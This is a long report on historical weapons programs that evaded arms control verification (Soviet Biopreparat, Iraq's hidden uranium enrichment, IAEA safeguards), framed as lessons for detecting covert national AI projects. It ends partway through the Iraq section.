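# Clandestine weapons programs that evaded arms control verification, and what they imply for detecting covert AI projects

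## What each set of rules let inspectors see

Verification means checking whether the parties to an arms control agreement are keeping it. Since the 1970s, several governments have run weapons programs that verification missed for years or did not cover at all. The Soviet Union kept a germ weapons program, Biopreparat, inside its drug industry. Iraq tried to enrich uranium in secret while international inspectors were visiting its reactors. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan and his partners sold enrichment equipment to governments that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Syria built a reactor in the desert at Al Kibar without telling inspectors, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 2007.

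Researchers studying possible AI agreements have returned to this history because a government subject to limits on AI development could also report most of its computing sites and leave one out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on the nuclear case because most of the ambitious verification work since the Second World War happened there. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counts only two major agreements with verification requirements, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This count excludes the Biological Weapons Convention, which Biopreparat violated.

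### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons designed to deliver them. Whether production is legal therefore depends on its purpose. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so an outsider checking whether a plant was legal would have to get inside, find out what it made, and judge whether the country had a peaceful need for that much.

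The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate and did not require parties to list their sites or accept visits. A party with suspicions could consult the suspected state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. In practice, outsiders could learn about Soviet germ work only from spies, people who left, and national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception.

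### Safeguards on what a state declared

Nuclear weapons had far more elaborate rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the template for these "comprehensive" safeguards agreements.

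The system works like an audit. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material. It also supplies design information on each facility. The agency divides the facilities into "material balance areas", zones small enough that someone can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators keep books for each area, and the state reports changes every month. The operator periodically takes a physical inventory. Inspectors then compare the amount recorded in the books with the amount present, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for". Seals and cameras cover the intervals between visits. The end result is a statement, for each area, of how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

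Safeguards were to apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities anywhere in the state's territory, but inspectors' access was much narrower. On a routine inspection, IAEA staff could see only the records and the "strategic points" agreed beforehand with the state. They normally gave a week's notice for a reactor and at least 24 hours' notice for a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, though the agency could make some visits unannounced. The state could object to individual inspectors and send its own people as escorts.

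The amount of inspection also depended on what the state had declared. INFCIRC/153 capped routine inspection at a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 working days, for each reactor, and allowed more for plants that handle large amounts of sensitive material. A state that declared little got few visits, whatever its ambitions. *Controlling the Bomb* (1993), an American policy paper sceptical of the agency, complained that Germany and Japan had inspectors constantly while Iraq had relatively few.

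Until 1992, the rules also let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to send preliminary design information, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. A government could therefore put up the walls and install much of the machinery before it had to report the plant. An undeclared site is a facility that a state should have reported to inspectors but did not, so a half-built plant discovered before that deadline might not have counted as a violation.

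INFCIRC/153 let the IAEA ask for a "special inspection" at places beyond the agreed strategic points if it judged that the state's information was inadequate. But the agency first had to consult the state, and access required the state's agreement. If the state refused, the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member governments, could declare the matter urgent and call on the state to comply. *Controlling the Bomb* reports that the IAEA ordered no such inspection in Iraq before the 1991 war because it feared upsetting the consensus among members that it relied on. The agency would also have needed to know which sites to ask for, and for that it depended heavily on tips from national intelligence services, which were free to withhold them.

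### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state has two uranium plants, one in the north and one in the south, and declares only the northern one, with 300 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors measure 299.6 kilograms there, which is within the error of their instruments, and the seals and camera footage also match the declaration. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspecting the northern plant more carefully will not reveal this unless the southern plant is using material from the northern one.

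The old rules seem to have given the IAEA a duty to check that states had declared everything, including sites like the southern plant, but for two decades it lacked the information and access to do this well. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2026 that safeguards were not designed to reliably uncover what states choose to conceal. That fairly describes practice before 1991, but it goes too far as a reading of the law if Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, is right. INFCIRC/153 refers to diversion of material "required to be safeguarded", and a state must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, so the phrase covers hidden material. Otherwise, Carlson points out, a government could escape the ban simply by not declaring material. Carlson blames some of the confusion on the agency's own 2001 glossary, which illustrated diversion as the removal of *declared*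 material from a safeguarded facility. The Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997 after Iraq's exposure, was meant to supply the missing information and access.

Checking that a declaration is complete also takes much more work than checking that it is correct, even when the state cooperates. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, joined the treaty and in 1993 announced what it had done. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes how inspectors checked its declaration. They easily confirmed that the declared highly enriched uranium was in storage. To find out whether there was more, they used the enrichment plant's historical records to recalculate its output for every day it had run, interviewed staff and measured samples of the waste. The result agreed with the declaration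 to within 25 kilograms, about 5 percent of the stock. The IAEA concluded that it had no evidence of anything missing, which does not establish that nothing was missing. It could reach even this conclusion only because South Africa had opened its files and sites and let inspectors question its staff.

### How much, and how soon

Even at a declared plant, nobody can weigh every gram every day, so the IAEA had to decide how large a loss it must catch and how quickly. It measures size in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For speed, INFCIRC/153 sets the objective of "timely detection". To put a number on this, the agency estimated conversion time, which is how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts, and set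 detection goals of roughly the same order of magnitude. These goals apply where the agency has not been able to conclude that a state has no undeclared material. The figures below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, except for the goals, which come from its 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
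| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

By the agency's own estimates, a state could finish converting stolen plutonium metal weeks before the monthly check was due. The margin of error in South Africa could also have hidden nearly one significant quantity, as the agency defines it.

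Critics dispute the quantities too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that the significant quantity is not the minimum amount needed for a weapon, though it is often cited that way. He also notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower number would mean inspecting about twice as often, which would be hard for an underfunded agency, and member states would fight over it. This weakens the protection of declared stocks, but it matters less for plants that inspectors never entered.

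The 2001 glossary also gives detection probabilities for the accounting. Inspectors plan their sampling so that, if a given amount has gone missing, they have a 90 percent chance of noticing (the "high" setting) or a 20 percent chance (the "low" one), and they usually accept a false alarm rate of no more than 5 percent. These probabilities apply only when material has left a stock that the inspectors know about. Accounting in the north has no chance of detecting the southern plant, which runs on its own uranium.

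### Sellers, and a state outside the treaty

A government that wants an unreported plant usually has to buy parts for it abroad, so exporting countries set up their own controls. In 1974 a group of them, the Zangger Committee, issued a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment that members would export only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France (then outside the treaty), extended these controls from 1976. Both arrangements were understandings among governments, and each government had to enforce them through its own licensing offices and customs service.

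The suppliers' export controls had two gaps that matter for the cases. The first was that much of what goes into an enrichment plant is dual-use, meaning that ordinary industry buys it too, and according to *Controlling the Bomb* the suppliers turned to such goods as a group only in March 1991. The second gap was between export controls and inspections. The IAEA belonged to neither supplier group, and a voluntary scheme for states to report their trade in listed equipment to the agency began only in 1993. Before that, customs officers and inspectors had no routine way to tell each other about a suspicious order or building.

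Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has "item-specific" agreements, under which the IAEA safeguards only the facilities and materials that each agreement names. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's annual findings for Pakistan, India and Israel concluded only that the items under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use, and drew no conclusion about anything else in those countries. Pakistan therefore had no duty to declare an enrichment plant outside its agreements, so inspectors had no declaration of it to check for correctness or completeness. Khan's suppliers could break their own countries' export laws, and his customers could break the treaty, but Pakistan did not have to tell inspectors about the place the technology came from.

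### Detecting, proving, acting

Detection, proof and response can happen years apart, or not at all, but people often lump them together when they say that a verification system "caught" a cheat. Detection means that an outside government or inspectorate has good grounds to believe that a violation is going on. Proof means that it can persuade others, who may be friends of the accused and may not be allowed to see the satellite picture or meet the informant. Response is whatever anyone then does about the violation.

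Nuclear safeguards have a written procedure for handling inspectors' findings. Inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, the agency's Statute says it must call on the state to remedy it and must inform the Security Council and the General Assembly. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 knew that inspectors were unlikely to find a bomb, so they set a burden of proof that could be met without one. Detecting diversion "for purposes unknown" is enough, and the Board may report a state because the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. But the state must get every reasonable opportunity to explain itself, and by Carlson's account the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not.

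By 2022 the Board had made six such findings: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011. The finding on Syria came four years after its reactor was destroyed. The finding on Iraq followed its defeat in a war, which had forced it to admit inspectors on terms that no treaty member would have accepted voluntarily. North Korea's case shows that detection alone is not enough. Inspectors noticed that the country's statements about its plutonium were inconsistent, and the Board reported it, but North Korea later expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested nuclear weapons. The IAEA has no enforcement power, so enforcement falls to the Security Council and individual governments, which may disagree or have other interests in their dealings with the offending country.

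A case report is good evidence of how a program stayed hidden. It can establish what cover explained the buildings and purchases, which inspectors came close, who finally noticed, and the detection lag, meaning the time between a program's start and its discovery from outside. It is poor evidence of how common such programs are, because a program enters the record only after somebody finds it or its owners confess. Baker reports that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had zero *known* major failures, but a perfectly hidden violation would leave the same record as no violation. The known cases may also be a skewed sample, with too many programs that were large, leaky or unlucky, so even a large number of well-documented cases can't by themselves show how many programs were never found.

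## Biopreparat, a germ weapons program inside the Soviet drug industry

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and ratified it in February 1975, claiming that it had no biological weapons to report. But in 1971 its leaders had secretly decreed a new and much larger program to develop them. Another secret decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, a civilian organization, to do much of the work under cover of a medicines business.

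### Two decrees and a civilian front

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928, so the 1971 decree expanded an existing program. Smithson (2025), who has visited 16 of the Soviet sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that by the late 1960s the generals had plenty of nuclear weapons and cared less about germs. Much of the push for something new came from biologists. Their field had lost decades to Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural theorist who rejected genetics and used his ties to the secret police to crush opponents. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good Kremlin connections, argued in an influential paper that the latest biotechnology could produce better weapons. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that scientists like Ovchinnikov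 chose to "play the military card" to get genetic engineering into Soviet laboratories. Lecture slides published in 2013 by CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, give the same motive and add that the defense ministry wasn't enthusiastic.

The United States may have contributed to the Soviet decision too. President Nixon ended the US germ weapons program in 1969, which gave Moscow a chance to get ahead. From about 1965 to 1971, the FBI and the US Army also fed Soviet intelligence false documents, which they used after Nixon's decision to suggest that a secret American program continued. However, the CISSM history found no mention of the operation in any available Politburo paper, and no informant had heard of it.

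The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers jointly issued the 1971 decree. In 1972 the government set up a secret council under the Academy of Sciences to supervise the work, and the 1973 decree created Biopreparat to carry out the council's decisions. The treaty text took its final form in the same period. Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

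Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization under the ministries that ran medicine and microbiology. Many of its plants did make drugs and veterinary products, both for Soviet customers and for export. But the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defense funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff, supervised its work and coordinated it with the army's own germ institutes.

Estimates of the program's size differ, mostly over what to count as a site.

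| Part of the program | Smithson | CISSM |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 sites; about 30,000 staff on weapons work | 5 main sites and 40 others |
| Ministry of Defense | a dozen or so institutes; about 15,000 staff | 4 institutes and a test island |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 sites; about 10,000 staff | 5 institutes and some reserve plants |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 institutes | 4 main institutes |
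| Whole program | 40–50 sites; about 65,000 staff | no total |

Smithson's site counts add up to more than her total. They come to more than 70 once roughly a dozen health ministry institutes are included, probably because some institutes contributed a project or two without belonging to the core. The figure of 65,000 staff is best treated as a rough estimate. Much of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat employees, and Zilinskas notes that even their managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. The military officers who ran the program have only ever denied it.

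### How the secret held

Biopreparat had an unusually good cover for its secret program's staff, purchases and buildings because it did some real civilian work. According to the CISSM slides, an estimated 15 percent of the work at its institutes was civilian. The institutes did this work to have something to show the local population. A visitor could walk through a working medicines plant and see nothing out of place. Insiders called a site's cover story its "legend".

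The scientists lived in remote, closed cities that did not appear on maps, which also helped hide the program. Their institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and Biopreparat itself was P.O. Box A-1063. Even in its own papers, the Central Committee called the program "special problems".

Then came compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information that his or her own task requires. Smithson describes four levels of admission to the secret, with a signed promise of silence at each:

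1. A recruit knew only a research topic, such as what makes a bacterium cause disease. The rules forbade talking to the laboratory next door, which struck newcomers as odd, since scientists normally talk shop all the time.
2. The scientist learned that the work had a military purpose, but heard that it was purely defensive, a response to an aggressive American program. One scientist vomited within minutes of being told even this much.
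3. The scientist learned that the work was offensive and got an overview of some of the weapons.
4. The scientist received details of particular weapons projects and some of the connections between them.

The lie at the second level explained the guards and fences that people had noticed next door. It also made the work sound lawful, because the convention permits defensive research. Anyone who leaked from that level would have described a legal program.

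The CISSM slides describe three levels: an "open legend" of civilian work, a "closed legend" of defensive work, and the truth. This appears to be the same system with the last two steps merged. According to the slides, about 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, had clearance for offensive work. The rest were not necessarily fooled. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that one would have to be a child not to understand what the work was for.

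Scientists who guessed the truth had nobody safe to tell. The KGB's Third Main Directorate guarded the whole complex and spied on its workers, and two KGB departments inside every institute controlled its documents and communications. Censors reviewed everything published or broadcast. *Pravda* announced that the convention had taken effect but did not print the two articles containing its main obligations, and Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. Only a few of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. Staff received high pay and access to special shops and holiday resorts, and according to Smithson, many who objected to the work felt they could not quit without extreme consequences. The large staff gave the secret many chances to leak, but no senior figure escaped until 1989.

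The program was also secret within the Soviet government. According to the CISSM slides, by 1990 only four people officially knew everything about it: Mikhail Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defense industry. Soviet diplomats had to defend the program even though their own colleagues would not describe it to them.

### What satellites and trade records could show

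A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, purchases or a building's shape. Germ weapons facilities have very few signatures visible from outside. Smithson writes that peaceful and military work are barely easier to tell apart even inside the building, because the same fermenters serve both purposes. Satellites could photograph a fenced institute in a forest, but the images could not show why it was fenced. The US State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, still finds it hard to separate some of Iran's public health research and drug production from work that the convention forbids.

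The program left few traces in trade because it relied mainly on domestic resources and bought little abroad. The Ministry of Trade covertly purchased some equipment and animals, and the KGB collected samples overseas. According to the CISSM slides, Soviet allies also helped, with East Germany providing the largest fermenters and Czechoslovakia a test facility. Western customs officers would not normally have seen orders like these.

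Outsiders learned about Soviet germ weapons mostly from people, even long before Biopreparat. Western intelligence knew very little about these weapons between the world wars. Zilinskas recounts that German officers later learned more by questioning Soviet prisoners of war who had worked in military facilities. Some of what the prisoners said was wrong, but much of it was useful, and the Americans obtained it when they captured two of the officers in 1945.

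By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on the modern program, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later inspected the Soviet sites. Washington had formally raised Soviet non-compliance in a report to Congress in January 1984. So Western governments suspected the program for years, but their evidence, the best of which came from an accident, was not strong enough to make presidents and prime ministers act.

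### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. People can catch anthrax from infected meat, but the city also had a closed biological institute that belonged to the Ministry of Defense.

By early 1980 US intelligence had second-hand accounts of the deaths, some from Soviet émigrés, and satellite pictures that seemed to show roadblocks and decontamination work near the military compound. In March, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva, Washington asked Moscow to explain. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. They repeated this through six or seven American protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and the foreign ministry complained that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

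Both explanations fitted what outsiders could confirm, which was that people had died of anthrax in a city with a military laboratory. Autopsy results and the victims' addresses could have shown which was right, but nobody outside the Soviet Union had them. Contaminated meat should have infected people through the gut or skin, and the victims should have been scattered wherever it was sold. Spores released into the air should have infected the lungs of people who were downwind of one point on one day.

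Independent scientists were split. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and new cases had appeared for about six weeks. That seemed too long for a single cloud, since many experts expected people who inhaled spores to fall ill within days. The US government could not show its sources, and its credibility had suffered from a separate charge, doubted by many scientists, that Soviet allies were spraying toxins in Southeast Asia. The CISSM history later concluded that the Soviet program had not produced those toxins. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on Sverdlovsk in 1980, came to find the meat story plausible. Soviet health officials presented it with medical detail in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988.

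The evidence became available only after the Soviet Union fell. The KGB had seized the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which pointed to infection through the lungs. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992. They used the pathologists' notes, grave markers, surviving lists and interviews with families to plot where the victims had lived and worked at the start of April 1979.

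Meselson and colleagues published the result in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had worked or lived in a narrow strip running from the military institute to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax in villages further south along the same line. The strip best matched the wind direction on Monday, 2 April, shortly before the outbreak. Some people fell ill as much as six weeks later. These late cases had seemed to support the contaminated-meat explanation, but they were also consistent with a single release.

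The study settled where the anthrax came from, and it is more persuasive because its leader had once leaned toward a different explanation. It could not establish what the institute was making, how much, or why, and whether a country has broken the convention depends on those answers. It also appeared 15 years after the deaths and depended on access that the Soviet government would never have granted.

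### A defector and a private protest

Soviet leaders had begun to worry about inspectors before any senior insider defected. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing its germ weapons, because negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a schedule of about 18 months for destroying the most incriminating evidence, the stockpiles and filling lines, but the defense ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions into 1990. Meanwhile, according to Smithson, Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan in 1987 to develop new agents and build more production facilities.

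In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His debriefing took several months. Kelly credits him with the first account of the program's nature and scale credible enough to reach the top of the British and American governments. Pasechnik defected 18 years after the decree that started the program, and more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

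The British and American governments protested jointly and privately on 15 May 1990. They told the Soviet side that they hoped to settle the matter without public discussion. Neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev, who was negotiating deep cuts in other weapons while Germany was reuniting and the Baltic republics were breaking away.

Zaikov sent Gorbachev a three-page memo that described the program, though it contained some disinformation and claimed that the Americans were doing the same. Gorbachev told the Western leaders that he didn't know but would find out, and later told them that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. Biopreparat and the commission that ran the arms industry drafted the official reply. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, now better known as Ken Alibek, delivered it to a deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. Karpov told him that he knew what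 work Alibek did and that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek later called the document a lie from beginning to end.

### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev invited British and American experts to see Biopreparat sites. The two sides spent months negotiating the number of sites and their boundaries, the length of visits, the size of the team, the rules on recording, and even vaccinations. They also agreed in advance which facilities the team would see. Kelly, who took part, writes that these talks gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

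The team visited four institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad, all of which Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of parts of the main building, and the two sides argued over access to a test chamber. Technical staff at Vector, in Koltsovo, admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that test chambers were agricultural equipment and that some suspicious machinery was for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents, the two sides argued over taking samples, and conversation was stilted.

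The team nonetheless came away convinced. The visitors had no honest declaration to check, so they compared what they saw with what Pasechnik had told them, and his account held up. The reports remain classified, so outsiders must rely for much of this on Kelly, who worked for one of the accusing governments. But Alibek had been among the Soviet hosts, and after he defected to the United States in the fall of 1992, he confirmed that they had deceived the visitors before and during the visits.

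Moscow had also asked for visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, where it saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from before 1969. The team claimed the United States was keeping a weapons capability in storage. Kelly came to regard this reciprocity as the first step in the erosion of Western confidence, because an inquiry into one country's violation became an exchange of accusations. He also thought it helped keep the visits going, since the directors of secret institutes found them easier to accept when Americans had to submit to them too.

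### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral process

After the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin told the British and American governments privately that the Soviets had lied. In April 1992 he publicly acknowledged the program and issued a decree ending it. He was slower to act against the people who had run it. He put General Anatoly Kuntsevich in charge of the commission overseeing the shutdown, then promised to fire him and several colleagues, including Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, but never did, according to the CISSM slides.

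In August 1992, after another defector reported continuing violations at Pasechnik's old institute, Britain and the United States protested again. This led to a joint statement in September, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. According to the CISSM slides, the agreement also promised access to military sites.

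The first test was a Russian commission of inquiry into the Leningrad institute that November. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on, and the commission found nothing improper. In late 1993 and early 1994 the Western teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk, each on about a day's notice. Three of the four sites either shared their grounds with other suspect organizations or had close ties to one. The Russian side defined each site by its legal ownership, so the inspectors could not enter a neighboring building that belonged to another organization. They could have requested that building as a separate visit, but they were entitled to only four visits and would have had to give up another site.

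Three of the plants, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, showed signs of weapons work done since 1975: hardened buildings for large-scale production, stronger germ containment than their current products needed, and room for weapons-filling lines. Kelly judged that the visits confirmed the intelligence but did not provide a "smoking gun". A state that keeps its vaccine plants can say that an oversized building was a reserve for wartime medicine, though filling lines are harder to explain.

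The return visits angered the American drug industry. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly lists the industry's anger among the reasons Washington later rejected a plan to provide inspectors for the convention.

Procedural disputes then slowed the talks. Russian negotiators wanted agreed definitions and "rules of the road" before anyone could enter a military site, and they demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own past programs. Russia responded in October 1994 with a presentation that fell far short of what the two countries expected. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state and got no answer, and the process ended.

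Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure. The CISSM history holds that the Russian military deliberately used reciprocity and definitions to kill the talks. Kelly agrees that Russia would not account for its program, but he also blames a lack of collective resolve, since Western leaders had other business with Moscow that looked easier to finish. The unanswered letter fits his explanation, though by then the Russians had been stalling for more than two years.

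### What remains closed in Russia

Kelly considered Biopreparat peripheral to the program. It provided respectability, expertise and technology, while the weapons belonged to the military. The British and American teams never got into the military institutes, and basic questions about them are still open, including whom the weapons were meant for and what the three main institutes have done since 1992.

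In its April 2025 report, the US State Department assesses that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and maintains an offensive one today. The department says key military sites from the Soviet program remain inaccessible to outsiders. Members of the convention have a political commitment to file annual declarations, but Russia's have never mentioned any of the defense ministry's sites. Renovation continued in 2024 at a military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on weapons. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program, so an insider who came forward as Pasechnik did could be prosecuted even for describing only the Soviet-era work.

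This is one government's judgment of a rival, and the public version gives conclusions without most of the evidence. Washington's language has also hardened, and the April 2021 edition was the first to state explicitly that Russia maintains an offensive program, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a commentary in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. The secrecy and the incomplete declarations are well documented, but the claim that weapons work continues is harder for outsiders to check, because a renovated virus institute could also be used to defend against disease. When Kelly wrote in 2002, Western experts disagreed about whether the program was active, dormant or beyond revival. He thought it remotely possible that Russia had stopped, and he believed only a full account from Moscow could settle the question.

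## Iraq's secret uranium enrichment beside inspected reactors, 1981 to 1991

Unlike Biopreparat, which faced no routine inspections because the germ weapons ban did not provide for any, Iraq's nuclear scientists had to get past inspectors. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to around 90 percent for weapons. Outsiders did not discover Iraq's main enrichment program until after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

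### The strike on Osirak

In 1976 Iraq bought a large research reactor from France, usually called Osirak, to be built at Tuwaitha. Running a reactor produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, had described buying a French reactor as "the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile, *Iraq Nuclear Overview*. Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up.

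The physicist David Albright, who later took part in the inspections of Iraq, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that Iraqi scientists calculated in 1979 that the Osirak reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high and Israeli ones about four times as high. To make one significant quantity (8 kilograms), Iraq would have needed at least four years by its own figure and about one year by Israel's, with inspectors visiting the reactor throughout. Iraq has denied that it meant to make plutonium there outside safeguards.

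People still argue about whether the strike pushed Iraq into a larger, hidden effort. The main witness for this view, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the British-educated physicist who ran the enrichment program, told inspectors that the attack was a good catalyst and that the program could not have gone ahead without it. The dates fit his account, since Iraq formally decided in late 1981 to enrich uranium and to pursue any work outside safeguards in the utmost secrecy. But Jaffar was speaking for a defeated government that had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. Jay Davis and David Kay, who served on the 1991 inspection teams, heard a good deal of this and wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavor.

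There is also evidence that Iraq was interested in enrichment before the strike. Albright found from Iraqi documents and an interview with the former program official Khidhir Hamza that related work had begun in the 1970s. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that in 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about how one of its large magnets was built. André Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq wanted to use magnets to enrich uranium. This is Gsponer's own account, which he published himself, but it agrees with Albright's evidence and with what inspectors later found.

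The strike on Osirak probably made Iraq's enrichment effort bigger and more secret, though it did not give Iraq the idea. It also set back Iraq's work on plutonium badly. France and Iraq failed to agree on rebuilding Osirak, and Iraq then planned a secret reactor but let the project lapse in 1988, when enrichment needed the resources. Nobody can say whether Iraq would have reached a bomb sooner with Osirak standing. The effect on verification is clearer, because inspectors would have visited Osirak regularly but had no routine access to the buildings that replaced it.

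### A quarter of Tuwaitha

At Tuwaitha, IAEA inspectors saw two small research reactors, a fuel fabrication laboratory and a storage facility. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former safeguards official who led one of the 1991 inspections, these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about what happened on the rest of it, but the IAEA had no hard information.

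Iraq put most of its secret nuclear work into the Tuwaitha buildings that it had not declared. By 1987 several uranium enrichment machines were running in one of them, Building 80, and they produced their first enriched uranium in the spring of 1988. Inspectors walked past the building because Iraq had declared no material there, so it was not among the points they could visit. Davis and Kay also found no record that any treaty member had ever asked for a special inspection in Iraq or offered information to justify one. Baute (2004), who directed the agency's Iraq office when he wrote *Timeline Iraq*, blames an assumption governments shared at the time that states which had joined the treaty would keep their promises, so inspectors only needed to check what those states declared.

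Iraq also cheated in the part of its program that inspectors did see. Its scientists made some fuel elements themselves, irradiated them in the Soviet-built reactor, and separated a few grams of plutonium. They interrupted the irradiations so that inspectors would not catch them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, a history drawn mostly from UN findings. Iraq separated about 6 grams in total, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, and half of it came from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. This was far too little for a weapon, but it gave Iraqi chemists practice and showed that they could break the rules inside an inspected reactor.

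None of this changed the official findings. On 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors had been to Iraq and could account for all the material under safeguards. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Douglas Hogg, a foreign office minister, reported this to an MP who had asked about inspections. A week later, when another MP questioned how reliable the result was, Hogg replied that the government had confidence in the agency's procedures (Hansard). A year later he told Parliament that Iraq had circumvented those safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

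The November 1990 announcement was accurate, because the inspectors had counted the reactor fuel and found none missing. But people took it as reassurance about Iraq as a whole, when it was evidence only about the fuel.

### A method that experts had written off

Iraq tried at least five ways of enriching uranium and put the most effort into electromagnetic isotope separation. This method sends a stream of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms slightly more than those of the heavier atoms, so the two land in different collectors. During the Second World War, the United States used machines of this kind, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It then switched to a cheaper method and published much of the calutron technology.

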